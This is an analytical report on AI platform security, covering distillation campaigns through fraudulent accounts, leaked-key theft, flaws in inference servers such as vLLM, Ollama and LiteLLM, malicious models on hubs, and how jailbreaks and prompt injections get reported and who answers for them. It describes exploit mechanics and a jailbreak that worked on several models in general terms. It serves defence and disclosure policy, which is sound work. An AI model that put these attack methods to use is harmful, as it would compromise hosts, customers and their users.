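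Anthropic held most of the evidence. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Network addresses and request metadata (such as when and how a program sends a request) helped Anthropic attribute the campaigns, and other companies confirmed some of the findings on their own platforms. Many prompts looked harmless individually. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looked suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

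The operators also made the accounts' traffic harder to distinguish from ordinary use. One resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so many of the people behind the requests may have had no part in distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 exchanges per account on the busiest day, which a successful shop's chatbot could also reach.

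Moonshot's alleged traffic was much lower per account. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports 5,380 accounts and more than 23 million exchanges over the same months. If those accounts produced all of the traffic evenly, each sent only about 46 requests a day. Some requests were live questions from Moonshot's own customers, who didn't know their words were going to Claude. Anthropic's investigation therefore exposed private material from people it had no reason to suspect.

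Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report, reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to requests for comment. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, names two warning signs: accounts that send thousands of requests instead of dozens, and large numbers of new accounts appearing at once. He thinks the practice is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

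### When a customer leaks its key

Customers are responsible for dealing with leaked keys, but they may not notice a leak for days. The service can cancel a leaked key in seconds. Four measures can reduce the damage.

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Caps the loss, however the thief got the key | The customer's product also stops at the limit |
| Leaked-key scanning | Finds keys in public code and datasets | Misses keys stolen from private systems |
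| Default logging | Helps the customer work out what happened | Stops nothing by itself, and stored text is a privacy risk |
| Automatic revocation | Ends the theft immediately | Breaks every program that uses the key |

Spending limits probably do the most good for the least effort. At $100,000 a day, a thief who starts at eight on Friday evening can run up $250,000 by eight on Monday morning. If the retailer normally spends $40 a day and the service sets a default limit of three times that, the bill for those four calendar days could not exceed $480. The service would have to enforce the limit as requests arrive, since an alert based on the next day's billing might come too late. A customer who expects a busy sale could raise the limit beforehand.

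Scanning and revocation work best together. A scan could also have found the credentials that an agent took from a public dataset in the July 2026 intrusion. Strangers can use a key once it is public, so the service can reasonably revoke it at once, without waiting for suspicious behaviour. Unusual traffic is much weaker evidence, because a sale or a new product can also cause it. In that case, the service could limit the key to its normal volume and contact the customer.

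For this purpose, logs need to record only the time, network address, model and size of each request. From these, the retailer could tell when the theft began and roughly what it cost.

Hosts can also make key leaks less likely. According to Microsoft's complaint, keys are the default way to log in to most Azure services, but Microsoft recommends its identity system, Entra ID, for production work. Microsoft could make Entra ID the default for new customers, since a small business such as a furniture shop is more likely to accept the default than to read the advice.

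The account's owner normally gets the bill, as Sysdig's description of the trade assumes. The published terms are less clear about whether the owner must pay for a thief's use. The customer agreement quoted in Microsoft's complaint makes customers responsible for use that breaks the agreement, and AWS makes Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their users send. Neither clause mentions stolen keys. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service itself and leaves customers in control of the security they add, which suggests that customers are responsible for leaked keys. Microsoft's complaint counts the stolen services as Microsoft's loss but doesn't state whether the customers had to pay.

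If the customer always pays for usage on stolen keys, the host earns money from the theft and has less reason to stop it quickly. A fairer rule would charge the customer up to the default spending limit and make the host cover the rest. This would give hosts a reason to enforce the limit and still give customers a reason to protect their keys.

### Sharing indicators between hosts

An attacker who loses an account on one service can open another elsewhere. Hosts can make this harder by sharing indicators, details such as a network address or a typical prompt that help others recognise the same attacker. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing helps Anthropic because the resale networks spread their traffic over its own service and the clouds that sell Claude. Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts sent through Bedrock,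 so it depends on AWS to notice the part of a campaign that runs there.

The older Bedrock documentation said that AWS might share classifier results with model developers, but not the text. The current version rules out sharing stored text and doesn't mention the results. Sharing total counts of alerts would help developers and reveal little about any one customer.

Developers have shared some information publicly. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed large extraction campaigns in February 2026, and that OpenAI told a US House committee about DeepSeek's alleged methods. Such disclosures warn the whole industry, but they come too late to stop a campaign in progress.

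Privacy is one obstacle to sharing this data, because network addresses and card details can identify people. Hashing the addresses doesn't solve this. IPv4, the older but still common address format, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone who receives the list can hash them all and look for matches. Hosts could instead use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

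Competition also complicates sharing, because indicators can reveal who a host's customers are and how much they use. Established companies could also use a shared list of banned customers to shut out a rival, and several of the companies Anthropic accuses sell competing models. An independent body could hold the list, so that no host can add a competitor until someone else has checked the evidence.

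False accusations do more damage once hosts share them. If one host wrongly links the web agency's 50 shops to an attack and others copy its decision, the shops could lose access everywhere. Each host might also take the others' suspensions as confirmation, although those suspensions all rest on the same mistake. Every shared entry should therefore name its source and describe the evidence. It should also expire after a set time, because network addresses pass to new users. A host that receives an entry should look for evidence in its own records before it suspends anyone, and the source should tell every recipient if the entry turns out to be wrong.

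Leaked keys are the easiest problem to start with. A host that finds a key issued by another company in a public file needs to tell only that company. The issuer can then check whether the key works, revoke it and warn the owner, and neither company has to accuse a customer of misuse.

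## Getting a flaw reported and repaired across a platform

Cancelling a leaked key makes every stolen copy useless, but nobody can do the same to a faulty inference server or a malicious model, because copies run on thousands of machines whose owners may not know anything is wrong.

Researchers normally handle flaws through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, the maintainer writes a fix, and the details come out once users have had time to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual time limit as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. A public flaw usually has a number, such as CVE-2025-30165, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Companies use these numbers to look up which versions of their software are unsafe.

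| Flaw | Who can repair it | Who needs to know | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in an inference server | Maintainers write the fix; whoever runs each copy installs it | Hosts and customers who run the server; projects that copied its code | Copies that nobody updates |
| Malicious model on a hub | The hub can remove it | Everyone who downloaded it; hosts that loaded it | Downloaded copies, and any machine where one has run |
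| Jailbreak that works on many models | Each developer can retrain; each host can filter | All the affected developers and hosts | Downloaded models, older versions and derivatives |

### A bug copied from project to project

In 2024 the security company Oligo found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages from other programs through ZeroMQ, a common messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle. Unpacking a pickle message can run code, just as opening a pickle model file can. Llama Stack didn't check who sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server.

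Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on 24 September 2024, and Meta released a fix on 10 October, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025). The fix replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data.

Oligo then found nearly the same flaw in other inference servers. Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, attributes this to developers copying code from one another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular, a software company, had borrowed from both projects.

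| Software | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check on messages | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Unfinished in November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | Vulnerable in November 2025 |

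Oligo published its analysis of Meta's flaw in January 2025, about four months before vLLM and NVIDIA repaired theirs. During that time, an attacker could have searched other projects for the same function, as Oligo did. Researchers who find a flaw can reduce this risk by looking for copies of the faulty code before publishing. Hosts can also search their own software for that code on the day a fix appears.

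vLLM's repair may also have left some users behind. A customer who had deliberately chosen the old engine, perhaps because a model needed it, wouldn't have benefited from a new default.

Lumelsky reports that thousands of ZeroMQ connections were open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Some of these connections may not be vulnerable, since ZeroMQ is safe when programs don't use it with pickle. SGLang's list of adopters includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but a company can use SGLang without leaving the faulty connection open. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making the problem sound large.

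vLLM had another serious flaw in 2026. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an invalid image made vLLM return an error message that contained a memory address. Computers place programs at unpredictable addresses to make attacks harder, and the leak reduced the attacker's guesses from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then exploit a bug in a video decoder to run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default installation of vLLM doesn't require users to log in.

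Version 0.14.1 fixed this flaw but contained another. Two of its files turned on "trust_remote_code" even if the user had turned it off, so a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on the server. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* attributes this to incomplete fixes for two earlier flaws. The new flaw mainly affected servers that loaded the NemotronVL or KimiK25 models, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*. A customer who ran one of those models on 0.14.1 would have had to update again.

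### Updating once or ten thousand times

The host of a managed service protects all its customers when it installs a fix, but on rented compute, each customer has to learn about the flaw, work out whether it applies to them, and install the fix without breaking anything.

People who run models on their own machines have the same work to do. Ollama, a popular program for this, had a flaw that probably affected more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). An attacker could send a GGUF model file with a stated size larger than its actual size. The file contained no malicious program for a scanner to find, but Ollama would read past the end of its data and copy whatever was next in memory into a new model. The attacker could then tell Ollama to upload that model to the attacker's server. The stolen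 memory might include access keys, a chatbot's standing instructions and other users' conversations.

Customers also need to know how urgent an update is, and that can change. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to different model services and holds the keys to all of them. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 let anyone with a valid LiteLLM key run commands on the gateway's machine. A company might have tolerated that risk if only its own staff had keys. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a second flaw, in a web library LiteLLM uses, let attackers in without a key. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed on 8 June that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 22 June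 to deal with it.

Version 1.83.7 fixed that flaw. In October the security company Check Point described two more, which affected every version before 1.83.9. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM* reports Check Point's advice to replace the stored keys if there is any sign that an intruder got in before the update, because stolen keys keep working after it. Some companies may not know they have LiteLLM. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* points out that other platforms and internal tools include it.

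A simple model shows how much central updating can help. Suppose 10,000 customers run a vulnerable server on rented machines, and half of those still exposed install the fix every *h* days. The average delay is then

*h* / ln 2.

If *h* is 14, customers are exposed for about 20 days on average, and more than 100 are still exposed after three months. A managed service that updates within 5 days cuts the average to about a quarter of that and leaves no customer exposed after the update. But if it takes 30 days, its customers are worse off than if they had managed their own servers, and they can't do anything about it.

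Maintainers can add further delays. According to *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* (Jackson, 2025), Wiz reported three linked flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server in May 2025, and news of the fix came in early August. A host that learns of a flaw privately during such a wait can restrict access to the affected servers, but customers on rented compute usually have to wait for the announcement.

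Cloud providers can make updating easier by offering ready-made machine images with current software and withdrawing old ones, so that a customer who starts a new server doesn't bring back a flaw that was already fixed.

### Repairs that customers never hear about

When a provider repairs the software behind a managed service, customers usually have nothing to install, so cloud companies have often fixed such flaws without assigning them CVE numbers. This spares customers thousands of notices that require no action, but it also hides information they may need. If the retailer's provider had fixed a leak between tenants last month, the retailer would want to know, because the leak could explain how a stranger got a customer's address. Other hosts with the same bug would want to know too.

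Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. Google Cloud made a similar promise that November. In June 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE number for EchoLeak, a prompt injection against its Copilot assistant that it had already fixed on its own servers.

These promises cover only critical flaws. A leak of a few conversations between tenants might not qualify, though it could matter a great deal to the people affected. Hosts also have a reason to rate flaws as less than critical, because a host that publishes fifty CVE numbers looks less safe than a competitor that publishes none.

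Severity ratings leave a lot to judgment. Meta's ZeroMQ flaw was scored 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. A better rule would be for cloud services to notify customers if anyone could have reached their data. The notice should say when the exposure began and ended and how customers can check whether it affected them.

### A malicious model that people have already downloaded

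A hub can delete a malicious model in seconds, but only after it learns about the model and decides to act. The remote-control malware that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face had 108 downloads in three days and was gone within two days of their report. If they reported it immediately and downloads continued at the same rate, people downloaded up to 72 more copies before it was removed, for a total of up to about 180. Deleting the model's page would not have removed any of those copies.

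Programs that download a model usually keep a local copy and may go on using it without contacting the hub. A company may have built the model into a container image or put it in a private catalogue. A managed service that accepts customers' models has its own copy. Someone may also have fine-tuned the model and published the result under another name.

Deleting these copies doesn't undo the damage. By the time the retailer's programmer hears about the model, its code may already have sent the database password to a stranger. The programmer has to assume the laptop is compromised and replace every password and key it held.

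To warn people, the hub has to know who they are. It can email users who were logged in when they downloaded the model. For anonymous downloads, it may have only a network address, which often identifies an internet provider or a large office rather than a person, so the retailer's programmer might never get a message.

The hub could reach more people by publishing the file's hash. Companies could then search their machines for the file, and a managed service could find every tenant that had loaded it. The hub would also need derivation records to find quantized or fine-tuned copies. It could leave a notice at the model's old address, so that programs requesting the model get a warning instead of a "not found" error.

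Most scanner alerts are false alarms, so someone should confirm that the model is malicious before the hub sends thousands of warnings. The hub can block new downloads earlier, because it can easily lift the block if the alert was false.

Sites that distribute ordinary software also have this problem. Help Net Security reports that attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index in March 2026. The index could withdraw those versions but couldn't remove them from machines where they were already installed.

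### Why a jailbreak doesn't fit an ordinary record

The CVE record for vLLM's video flaw lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Anyone who runs vLLM can check their version against that range to see whether they need to upgrade. A record of the fake holodeck jailbreak, which worked on nine models, would be much harder to write.

Repairs can be hard to confirm, partly because jailbreaks work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in 40% of attempts before an update and 4% afterwards, it is unclear whether the developer has fixed the flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that machine-learning models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Users of closed models also may not be able to see which version they are using, and researchers may be unable to reproduce a problem after the developer makes a change.

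Developers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. One developer may forbid a violent story that another permits, so the same story can be a flaw in one model and normal behaviour in another. It also isn't obvious how many records to create, since the 63 nearly identical holodeck attacks could be recorded as one flaw, or as nine if each model gets its own record.

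CVE records rarely cover a model's behaviour. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE records related to machine learning. Their count must exclude ordinary bugs in AI software, since vLLM alone has more than two records, and it also seems to miss EchoLeak.

A more useful record would describe the jailbreak and give its success rate on each model version tested. Developers and hosts could add results as they made changes. Nobody would have to declare the jailbreak fixed, and a customer could see, for example, that it had worked in 2 of the last 500 attempts.

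### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A disclosure policy specifies where to send reports and which flaws the company wants to hear about, but may offer no money. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such policies at 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

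They then studied the treatment of different flaws in more detail.

| Type of flaw | How often in scope |
|---|---|
| Extracting a copy of the model | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 27% |
| Hallucination (a made-up answer) | 17% |

Prompt injection flaws probably get reported and repaired more readily than jailbreaks because prompt injection resembles an ordinary security flaw, in which an outsider harms an innocent user. Some jailbreaks produce only mildly offensive text.

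The large companies divide their reporting channels along similar lines, according to Longpre and colleagues.

| Company | Security flaws | Unwanted model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI bug bounty, which accepts three of four categories of prompt attack | Content violations go through separate channels |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty run through Bugcrowd | A separate form for reporting content |
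| Anthropic | Disclosure programme run through HackerOne | A model-safety bounty, by invitation only |

Companies have good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, since a researcher could collect money for hundreds of rewordings, and retraining the model against one of them might not stop the next. But excluding jailbreaks from rewards discourages reports of the few that threaten a whole platform. A host could pay only for an attack that works on several unrelated models, or that gets one model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. It should also accept unpaid reports of the rest, because a researcher with nowhere to send a jailbreak may post it on social media.

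Each company in the table accepts reports only about its own systems. If someone jailbreaks Claude through Google's cloud, neither company's reporting form clearly covers the whole problem. Anthropic can retrain the model, but Google may be able to add a filter the same day. A managed service should therefore accept reports about any model it sells and forward them to the developer.

### One report for every affected company

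*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. It asked developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to all the companies affected. The proposals came out of a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

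*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system in which reports could carry tags and organizations could subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Every managed service that sells Llama could subscribe to the same tag as Meta.

*FLARE-AI* is the group's attempt to build this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems. One required 4 answers and another required 20. Many didn't ask for details that developers need, such as how the person had accessed the model. Claude behaves differently on Anthropic's website and inside someone else's coding tool, so a report that identifies the model only as "Claude" may be of little use.

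Their form works as follows.

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves images of child sexual abuse. The form refuses reports of such images and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
2. The form asks only the questions that fit those answers. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
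3. The software suggests developers, hubs, government bodies and public databases that should know.
4. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends all of them the same machine-readable report. Reporters can also download it and send it themselves.

The group launched the system as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that only a few organisations were receiving reports at launch. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen companies separately could take a day or more. Nobody has yet measured whether the new form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system can't yet trace a flaw from a model to its fine-tuned versions, so a report about the laboratory's model might never reach the small company or the retailer. The group leaves this problem to future work.

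Sending a report to more companies increases the risk of a leak. If nine companies receive it and each has a 2% chance of leaking it before a repair, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. That risk seems acceptable for a jailbreak that people are already using. For a secret flaw that gives control of a server, the finder might tell the maintainers and the largest hosts first.

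Specialists can help with such decisions. *FLARE-AI* connects to VINCE, a system for coordinating disclosure run by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon. CERT/CC staff can check whether other companies' products have the same weakness and can issue CVE numbers. But CERT/CC announced that CISA would launch its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, and would require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. Reporters who want CISA to act may therefore have to refile reports they sent to CERT/CC through *FLARE-AI*.

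In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms for legally protecting good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt them promise not to sue, waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne wanted to build on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers. In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint advice on running disclosure programmes. *Policy Pulse* (2026) says the advice includes language on legal protection.

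HackerOne's terms are voluntary and cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who tests the retailer's chatbot may also be testing the managed service and the laboratory's model. The retailer can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for the service's provider or the laboratory. A managed service could solve much of this problem by writing the same protection into its contracts with developers and customers.

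### Searching for flaws with AI

All these systems will have to handle more reports, because AI models have become good at finding bugs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. A month later, Anthropic reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In June Anthropic extended the project, called Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

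Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. This work is the most relevant to shared software, and Anthropic published detailed figures for it up to 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security companies | 1,752 |
| Real flaws of any severity, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical, among those checked | 1,094 |
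| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The 530 reports include an estimated 175 serious flaws that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers asked it to, so the stages don't strictly follow one another. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known repair. Anthropic explains that many reports were recent, that it probably misses some repairs, and that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

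Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to fix one of these serious bugs. If it calculated this from completed repairs, the figure is too low, because it leaves out flaws that are still unfixed, and the slowest repairs are the last to be counted.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomes the search for flaws but finds something "fishy" in the data because almost none of the flaws had been patched. It also criticises Anthropic for withholding details and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it could still publish how many projects had received reports and how long each had waited. Its update doesn't list the projects, so a host can't tell whether its own inference server was among them.

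The CVE catalogue is under pressure too. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a Cisco engineer's count of 174 new records a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. Participants at a CVE Program forum in July said the growing number of reports was adding work at every stage, from checking flaws to repairing them (CVE Program, 2026). They stressed that more known flaws don't automatically mean more risk, and that companies need to know which ones attackers can use.

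Two new programmes are trying to organise the work, though neither adds maintainers. The US government's Gold Eagle collects and ranks flaws and tries to stop different teams from searching the same software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites to pass AI-found flaws to open-source maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*.

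Companies can repair flaws faster in code they control. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of that speed to businesses fixing their own software. A managed service can also quickly fix the programs it wrote. If it finds a flaw in vLLM, it can repair its own copy immediately, but everyone else depends on the maintainers for a fix. The service should therefore send the maintainers a tested fix with its report and coordinate the timing so that its own update doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers before the maintainers release a fix.

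## How industry frameworks and contracts divide responsibility

A host's duty to repair a flaw or warn anyone about it depends partly on what it has agreed to do. Cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model, which lists the security tasks the provider performs and those it leaves to the customer. Contracts determine who pays when one side fails, and providers often promise less in them than the published lists suggest.

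### How duties move to the customer

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* starts with a company that runs all its computing in its own building and has to guard the premises, replace old hardware, patch the operating systems and decide who can log in. With each kind of cloud service, the provider takes over some of this work.

- With a finished application, often called software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the whole product. The customer decides who can use it, what data goes in and how to set it up.
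- With a managed service, or platform as a service (PaaS), the provider runs the machines, the operating system and the software that applications run on. The customer writes and secures its own application.
- With rented compute, or infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider secures the building, the network hardware and the physical machines. The customer looks after the operating system and everything installed on it.

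If a retailer buys a ready-made chatbot, the seller patches the inference server. If it uses a managed model service, the host patches the server, and if it rents a machine, its own programmers must do so. In every case, the retailer is responsible for its data, user accounts, staff laptops and settings.

The host decides which settings exist, so it can give customers new duties without renegotiating their contracts. Securosis criticised how AWS introduced its data-sharing setting but accepted that customers are responsible for their own configuration.

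Assigning responsibility to whoever controls a component works well for hardware and conventional software, because that party can usually fix it. Responsibility for a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is harder to assign. The host runs the model and the customer chose it, but often neither can change how it behaves.

### Four versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI product into a platform layer that runs the model, an application layer that connects the model to data and other software, and a usage layer that covers how people use the product. Microsoft builds filters against harmful requests, including jailbreaks, into its Azure OpenAI service, but its *Shared responsibility in the cloud* makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". *AI security and Zero Trust* puts model safety in the platform layer, and says that customers who build their own models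 on Azure's infrastructure manage the security of those models. Microsoft has a separate shared responsibility model for AI agents.

Microsoft advises companies to start with finished applications because these leave the customer with the fewest security responsibilities. The advice is sensible for a business such as a furniture shop, but Microsoft also sells these applications and so has a commercial interest in recommending them.

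Google secures the infrastructure and platform of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the new name for Vertex AI. It also makes new versions of its ready-made software images when it learns of vulnerabilities. Customers are responsible for using the latest version, securing their own applications, watching them for incidents and reporting any to Google. Google offers tools to help customers protect their data, code and models, but its list of duties doesn't mention prompt injection.

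*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) splits each security control into what Google does and what the customer should consider. For instance, Google cleans the training data for its Gemini models, while customers who fine-tune a model check the data they add. The paper is for customers who use Google's models or create new ones, so it doesn't settle who should have checked the training data of another company's open-weight model.

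Google calls its general approach "shared fate". The problem behind it, according to ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, is that customers can't see a tool's underlying security and the provider can't see how securely they use it. Google Cloud describes its help for customers who build their own models as tools and best practices, although the phrase "shared fate" suggests that Google shares its customers' losses.

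Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells Bedrock customers in *Prompt injection security* that it secures the data centres, the network and Bedrock itself, while responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack on databases, where the provider supplies a secure database and the customer has to write safe code.

The comparison with SQL injection is limited because a language model can't separate instructions from other text as reliably as a database can. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a real command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. The database comes with this feature, and the customer only has to use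 it. A language model, however, reads its instructions and the driver note together. Newer models give the developer's instructions more weight than other text, but all 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe still failed at least once.

A Bedrock customer could follow all of AWS's advice and still suffer a successful prompt injection. As AWS says, only the customer can limit which records the chatbot may read. AWS offers a filter, Bedrock Guardrails, and a check in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe, but customers have to turn these on.

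In July 2023, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, published a proposal, *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), that makes the provider of a managed service responsible for the security of the model and its training data. This gives hosts more responsibility than the other versions do. It was easier to defend when Azure was known for OpenAI's models and Google for its own, since a host that sells an unrelated developer's open-weight model has usually never seen the training data. The proposal also makes customers of rented compute responsible for the physical infrastructure, which the provider supplies. That is probably a mistake, as the companies that wrote the other versions assign this responsibility to the provider.

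| Publisher | What the host secures on a managed service | Who deals with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The hosting environment and platform-level filters | The customer |
| Google Cloud | The infrastructure and the platform | Not stated; the customer secures its application |
| AWS | The infrastructure and Bedrock itself | The customer |
| Manral, for the CSA | The infrastructure, the model and its training data | The host may supply some controls; the customer handles the rest |

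### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

On 26 May 2026, CoSAI published a more detailed framework, meant to work across companies. Its central rule is that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. CoSAI calls the party that does the work "responsible". The framework has five layers, and the customer's share of each depends on the kind of service.

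| Layer | Customer's tasks on a managed service | Host's tasks on a managed service | Customer's tasks on rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Governance, legal compliance, user training | Usage monitoring, administrative tools | Primary ownership |
| Information | Data governance, privacy controls | Identity systems, encryption | All of it |
| Application | Design, safety systems, secure connections | Development tools | All of it |
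| Platform | Choosing and fine-tuning the model | Model catalogue, computing, "basic guardrails" | Operating system, model serving, guardrails, monitoring |
| Model provider | Evaluating the model, choosing the supplier | Supplying the model, depending on its licence | Obtaining and deploying the model, and its safety |

CoSAI's eight roles are the model provider, the data provider, the platform provider, the operator of the serving software, the provider of agent software, the application developer, the people who govern the system, and its users. A managed model service usually combines the platform and serving roles. Whoever holds the serving role has to check models when loading them, refuse to run malicious ones, validate inputs, monitor outputs and test the service by attacking it. A managed service can do all of this to some extent because it loads the model files and handles every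 request.

The framework also has four operating models: finished applications, managed platforms, platforms for agents, and rented infrastructure. The retailer's chatbot fits two of them because the retailer has brought its own model to a managed service. CoSAI classifies Bedrock and Vertex AI as managed platforms but lists customers who bring their own model under rented infrastructure. It expects such mixtures and advises companies to choose an operating model for each component. The retailer and its host would still have to agree on the choice, because it determines who is responsible for the guardrails.

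The framework notes that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by that date, which is correct only in a narrow sense. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI projects into five scopes, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, according to how much of the model and data the customer owns. It lists security concerns for each scope but doesn't divide the tasks between AWS and the customer. AWS (2026) was already referring customers to this matrix, and to another for agents, in February. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* names CoSAI among the bodies that cite the original matrix, though the framework's 24 references don't include the original. AWS's documentation does make the customer responsible for prompt injection, so customers can work out much of AWS's position.

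### Does every part have exactly one owner?

CoSAI's overview table has 20 entries, one for each layer under each operating model. Seven entries contradict themselves by labeling a layer both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines a customer-owned layer as one for which the customer is fully accountable and the provider supplies no default controls, and a provider-managed layer as one that the provider owns and operates. On rented compute, all five layers have this contradiction. Another 11 entries combine "provider-managed" with "shared".

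The rule may mean that each side manages its own part of a layer. The detailed tables support this reading because they give the two sides different tasks. On rented compute, for example, the customer runs the serving software and the provider supplies computing, storage and networks. The rule also applies to components, so a layer with several components can have several owners.

The rule mostly holds for individual components. CoSAI assigns each of 17 components, from usage policies to computing infrastructure, exactly one accountable party.

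| Accountable party | Components |
|---|---|
| End user or organisation | 7 |
| Application developer | 4 |
| Model provider | 4 |
| Cloud or platform provider | 1 |
| Provider of an outside AI service, such as ChatGPT | 1 |

The cloud provider is responsible for only one component, the computing infrastructure. The model provider is responsible for content filtering, even though a laboratory that published open weights never sees the retailer's traffic. The managed service could filter every request but has only a supporting role.

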